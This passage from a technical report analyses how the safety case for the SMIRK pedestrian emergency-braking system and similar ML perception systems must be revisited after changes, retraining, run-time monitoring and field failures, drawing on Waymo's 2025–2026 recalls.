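ISO 21448 builds this repetition into its process. Borg and colleagues followed a simplified version:

1. Specify the function and its requirements.
2. Analyse the risks, and record those that are acceptable as they stand.
3. For the others, look for triggering conditions and judge whether the system would respond acceptably.
4. Verify the system in the known hazardous scenarios.
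5. Validate it by searching for unknown hazardous scenarios, and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet the ones that remain.

A bad result in step 3, 4 or 5 leads to a "functional modification", such as a better detector or a narrower operational design domain (ODD). The engineers then update the requirements and repeat the steps, each time adding to step 4 any hazardous scenarios they discovered in step 5.

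SMIRK's developers repeated this process when they found that the autoencoder in the safety cage could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range. They switched it off for objects within 10 metres. Because SMIRK starts using the camera 4 seconds before impact, this removes the autoencoder's check from the start only at closing speeds below 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h). At higher speeds, the cage examines the object before it comes within 10 metres, and any rejection still applies after that. The autoencoder worked better on the remaining objects when it was switched off within 30 metres, but this would have removed the check from the start at all closing speeds below 27 km/h.

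The developers did not update the requirements to match the change. SMIRK must still reject false positives that do not resemble the training data, with no exception for close objects. If a slow car approaches a traffic cone 8 metres ahead, only the detector and a few hand-written rules can now meet that requirement. An assessor should expect either a written exception with a reason or another safeguard.

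### A V-model built around data

Carmakers have long organised development as a V. Engineers work down the left arm from requirements to components, then test their way up the right arm from components to the complete vehicle. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) adapts the V to systems that contain trained networks and turns it into a cycle.

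On the left arm, engineers translate the ODD into conditions for one function, then into requirements for the data, and then into settings for generating the data. The right arm has five tests, each closer to real driving:

1. Simulated data that the engineers kept out of training.
2. Recorded real data, after the engineers have adapted the system to such data.
3. Silent testing, or shadow mode, in which the software runs in a real vehicle on live input but controls nothing.
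4. Tests on a proving ground, where the software does control the vehicle.
5. Driving on public roads.

After release, the team monitors the system and uses what it learns to revise the ODD, which starts the next cycle.

Ullrich and colleagues also explain how far back a team has to go after a failure. When a failure comes from the data, the engineers find out which of their descriptions include the failing case. The table applies this to SMIRK.

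| Where the failing case lies | What to revise | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Within the settings for generating data | The generated data | A stray pixel below a pedestrian's arm apparently made the labelled box much too large |
| Within the data requirements, outside the settings | The settings | The requirements include people standing still, but the slowest figure walks at 1 m/s |
| Within the ODD, outside the data requirements | The data requirements | The team's list of pedestrian types has no female road workers |
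| Outside the ODD | The ODD | A pedestrian at dusk |

The team then has to repeat every step that depends on the revised item.

Ullrich and colleagues illustrate their model with a hypothetical motorway example and leave the safety argument to each team. They also want real recordings to cover only a subset of the simulated conditions, partly for safety. But if nobody thought to simulate mailboxes, the recordings will not deliberately include any, and the team may first learn how the detector handles them during silent testing. Recording some ordinary drives at the start would be an inexpensive precaution.

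### Raising SMIRK's speed limit to 100 km/h

If a team wants SMIRK to work at up to 100 km/h instead of 70, only one number in the ODD changes. The table shows how this affects braking, assuming the same decelerations as before (7 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one).

| | 70 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at 4 s TTC, person standing | 78 m | 111 m |
| Distance at 4 s TTC, person running towards the car at 15 km/h | 94 m | 128 m |
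| Stopping distance, dry / wet | 27 m / 47 m | 55 m / 96 m |
| Time to find a standing person, dry / wet | 2.6 s / 1.6 s | 2.0 s / 0.5 s |
| Height in the image of a 1.8 m person at 4 s TTC, standing | 21 pixels | 15 pixels |

SMIRK's images show people up to 100 metres away, so for the first 0.4 seconds the detector would have to detect people further away than any in its training data. Two of the requirements would also lose their purpose. The 7% limit on misses applies within 50 metres, but even on dry asphalt the car would have to start braking at 55 metres. The accuracy target applies within 80 metres, but a car that first detected someone at that distance on a wet road would hit them at about 41 km/h.

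Some existing test results would count as failures at 100 km/h. Beyond 80 metres, the detector missed the boy in 24% of images and produced 507 of its 512 false positives on him. Borg and colleagues treat those images as outside the ODD, but at 100 km/h they would be inside it.

| Part of the safety case | What can stay | What the team must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Missed pedestrian and ghost braking | The ratings. Full braking from 100 km/h might raise ghost braking from S2 to S3, and so from ASIL C to ASIL D |
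| Requirements | Those on pose, size and appearance, apart from their 50 m range | All distance ranges; the 4 s threshold; the frame rate, since the car now travels 2.8 m between images |
| Radar | The formula for time to collision | Evidence that it detects people, including children, at 111 to 128 m |
| Data | Existing images, because the car stood still while recording them; the labelling script | Crossings at 110, 120 and 130 m (1,344 runs with pedestrians and 30 with shapes); 448 longer runs along the road |
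| Networks | The architecture, for now | Training of the detector and the autoencoder, and the threshold for each |
| Detector tests | The method and the existing slices | All results, with a new slice beyond 80 m |
| Whole-system tests | The scripts for the 38 scenarios | All 38 runs, plus new ones at 20 to 28 m/s, which raise the possible pedestrian combinations from 2,430 to 3,240 |
| Safety argument | Its structure | Every claim that uses a new result |

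The radar could be the hardest item. If a child reflects a quarter as much radar energy as an adult, a radar that can just detect a child at 111 metres must be able to detect an adult at 157 metres.

The half second on a wet road is uncomfortably short. Starting at 5 seconds instead of 4 would give the detector 1.5 seconds, but it would then have to find people 139 metres away, where a man is only 12 pixels tall. A higher-resolution camera would help, but the existing images would no longer match the car's sensor. SMIRK's team could rerun its scripts with the new camera, but a team that had recorded its images on real roads would have to record them again or argue that the old ones are still representative.

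### Retraining without any other change

Salay and colleagues expect teams to retrain often, and they designed ISCaP, their template for linking detection errors to crash risk, to limit the work each retraining creates. Its claims depend on the perception task, not on the network that performs it. They argue that after retraining, the team only has to remeasure the error rates on the same test sets and recalculate the risk. The structure of the argument does remain valid after retraining, but some of the evidence is less likely to, as their case study of a stopped car ahead shows.

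A retrained network can make new kinds of error. The template includes a claim that the listed misperception pattern covers every dangerous error this particular detector could make in the scenario. The case study considers only missed vehicles and assumes that the detector places the others correctly. If a new version missed fewer vehicles but placed a few of those it detects one lane to the left, the calculated risk would fall, even though the car might now hit vehicles that the detector had found.

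Retraining can also make the misses more concentrated. For uncrowded scenes, the case study uses a miss rate of 6.7% and calculates that 14 or more misses occur in about one approach in 87,000. If retraining cut the miss rate to 3%, the same formula would give one approach in 1.5 billion. But that gain would disappear if the new version always missed a few unusual cars, so the team has to check again how often one miss follows another.

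Retraining also usually comes with other changes. The figure of 14 misses depends on the frame rate, the car's top speed of 40 km/h and a tracker that drops an object after nine misses in a row. If the same software update made the tracker drop objects after four misses, to remove false objects sooner, nine misses would be enough for a crash instead of 14. At the old miss rate, the probability of the pattern would rise to about 1%, roughly 900 times the original probability. A larger network that processed fewer frames per second would also change the calculation.

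Salay and colleagues concede that the frequency of a scenario can depend on the detector. For example, a car that avoids busy roads because its detector performs badly there will encounter different situations if a better detector lets it use them.

Reusing the test sets is reasonable only while they remain independent of training. In the case study, the detector missed the car ahead in three of the 67 crowded test frames. If engineers study those three frames and add similar scenes to the training data, a better score on the 67 frames will overstate the improvement in other crowded scenes.

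For SMIRK, retraining the detector alone would not change the ODD, the hazards or the requirements. The team would have to choose the confidence threshold again and repeat the detector and whole-system tests. It would also have to retest the safety cage, even if the cage had not changed, because the cage's autoencoder takes the contents of the detector's box as input. A new detector that draws slightly wider boxes would change that input.

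The team should also compare the two versions case by case. Suppose the old detector missed 300 people in 10,000 test approaches and the new one misses 250. The new version could be detecting 120 people the old one missed while missing 70 the old one detected. If most of those 70 are road workers, the update would make the roads more dangerous for them, and the team should not release it just because the total number of misses fell.

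### Monitors that run in the car

A run-time monitor can detect some of a vehicle's perception failures as they happen in service. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a YOLOv4 pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Their rule, written in signal temporal logic, is that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car, the detector must report them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A tool turned the rule into a small program that needs less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector uses. When the detector breaks the rule, the car can slow down, stop or switch to a simpler backup. A monitor of this kind would address the hazard of failing to brake for a pedestrian, which SMIRK's safety cage makes worse because it can only prevent braking.

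In 100 runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, which would cause a lot of unnecessary slowing on a busy street.

The monitor depends on what the detector has already found. In one run, glare from a low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised the alarm because the detector had been reporting that person just before. If the glare had hidden the pedestrian from the start, the monitor would have had no earlier detections to use. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector classed the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a rule against it,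 but their formula uses the pedestrian's true class, which is not available while driving. The rule would work in simulation and on labelled recordings, but on the road a team would need a substitute, such as an alarm whenever an object classed as a statue moves.

### Safety indicators and the duty to report

Some problems become visible only across a fleet. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold puts that claim in doubt. Suppose a manufacturer claims at most one ghost braking per 10,000 hours and its fleet drives 30,000 hours a month. It should expect no more than three events a month. If the claim is true, eight or more will occur in only about 1% of months, so eight would be a sensible threshold for re-examining the argument.

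Missed pedestrians are harder to count because the car has no record of a person it did not detect, so engineers have to use indirect signs. For a system like SMIRK, they could save the images whenever the driver brakes hard for something the radar detected but the camera software rejected. Ullrich and colleagues report that Tesla has written more than 200 such triggers to find likely errors in its networks and collect the images for retraining. They add that Tesla has published no safety argument for moving a network from silent testing to control of the car.

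According to UN News (2026), the UN rules of June 2026 for automated driving systems require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service. The details are still under discussion. An agenda of the UN working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists in-service reporting and safety performance indicators as topics. Like the rest of the rules, this requirement does not cover emergency braking in a car with a driver.

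### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a remaining fault can harm. To raise SMIRK's speed limit from 70 to 100 km/h, the team could keep emergency braking active up to 70 and run the new version silently above that. The car would then collect images of people at 78 to 111 metres before anyone relied on the detector at that range. Silent testing can show when the car would have braked, but not how the driver behind would have reacted.

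Regulators can also issue permits that expand in stages. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted the American company Zoox the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi. The law firm Hunton (2026) reports that NHTSA can issue "Operational Authorizations" under the exemption and expand them as the technology matures. The exemption covers parts of eight vehicle standards, including those for windscreen wipers, mirrors and brakes. It is not a finding that Zoox's perception software is safe, which is one reason to expand its operation step by step.

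### Perception faults and planning faults on the road

When a vehicle fails in service, its engineers need to know whether the software failed to detect the danger or detected it and responded badly. Fixing a perception fault takes new data and probably retraining, while a planning fault requires a change to the driving logic. Retraining a detector that was already right would require a full round of testing and leave the fault in place.

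IIHS's experiment with reflective clothing points clearly to perception as the source of a braking failure. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) changed the dummy's clothes and the lighting but kept the dummy's movements and the car's speed the same. Under the brightest lighting, the Mazda CX-5 braked hard for a dummy in black but did not brake at all once the researchers added reflective strips. The braking decision should have been identical, so the sensors or the software that interprets them must have caused the difference. The samples were small, with at most three runs per condition from each side of the road. The strips were on black clothing, and Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the fluorescent clothes of real road workers would have the same effect.

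They suspect that standard test dummies encourage manufacturers to design for the dummy, and recommend that testing organisations vary its clothes. Until testing organisations do this, a carmaker could earn a good rating again without fixing the problem.

Ghost braking is harder to diagnose from outside. NHTSA's investigation of complaints about Tesla, for instance, ended without a recall. A driver can report that the car braked for no apparent reason, but cannot tell whether the camera software detected an object that was not there or the planner braked unnecessarily for a harmless one.

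Waymo owns its robotaxis and their logs, and its recalls describe the faults in more detail. In 2025 it recalled 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with obstacles in the road, including gates and chains, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). An earlier recall, in 2024, followed a collision with a utility pole. A crash with a chain can come from either kind of fault, since the software may have missed the chain or detected it and determined that the car could drive on.

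Waymo's flood recall of spring 2026, which covered 3,791 vehicles, was mainly about planning. The perception software had detected the water, but on faster roads the car might "slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo first tightened its limits on driving in bad weather, in effect narrowing the ODD. All the affected vehicles had an interim update by 20 April, and the recall process began four days later, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. Waymo was still working on the full remedy when the Los Angeles Times reported the recall in mid-May. Restricting the function first is a sensible way to use the SOTIF loop, because it takes hours, while a repair can take months.

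The most serious case of 2026 involved freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents in which a robotaxi drove onto a closed highway, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes them to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. The report had this wording on both 17 June and 2 July, and it leaves open whether planning, perception or both failed. To find out, engineers would have to replay each incident's logs and check whether the software had recognised the zone before the car entered it.

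Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways until it had a fix. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also barred the cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Sometimes neither perception nor planning after detection is clearly at fault. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo says the car detected the child at once. If so, the case resembles SMIRK's TC-OS-5, where detection in the first possible frame did not prevent the collision. It is then more useful to ask whether the car should have been driving more slowly past the school.

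Waymo reports that, over 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers as measured by crashes involving pedestrians. This result is compatible with repeated failures at floods and road works because those conditions make up a tiny share of the miles. An overall crash rate is therefore a poor indicator of safety in such conditions, and a team needs a separate indicator for each.

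Waymo's handling of school buses is the clearest example of a repair that did not work. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a bus with red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then drive on. This suggests a planning fault, although the car could also have lost track of the stop signal. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, then told NHTSA of five more incidents that month. Waymo agreed to a recall in December.

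The school district found the failure by counting violations, without access to Waymo's software or tests. Any manufacturer can do the same count after an update. To show with 95% confidence that a new version fails at fewer than 1% of stopped school buses, Waymo would need 299 representative encounters in a row without a violation.
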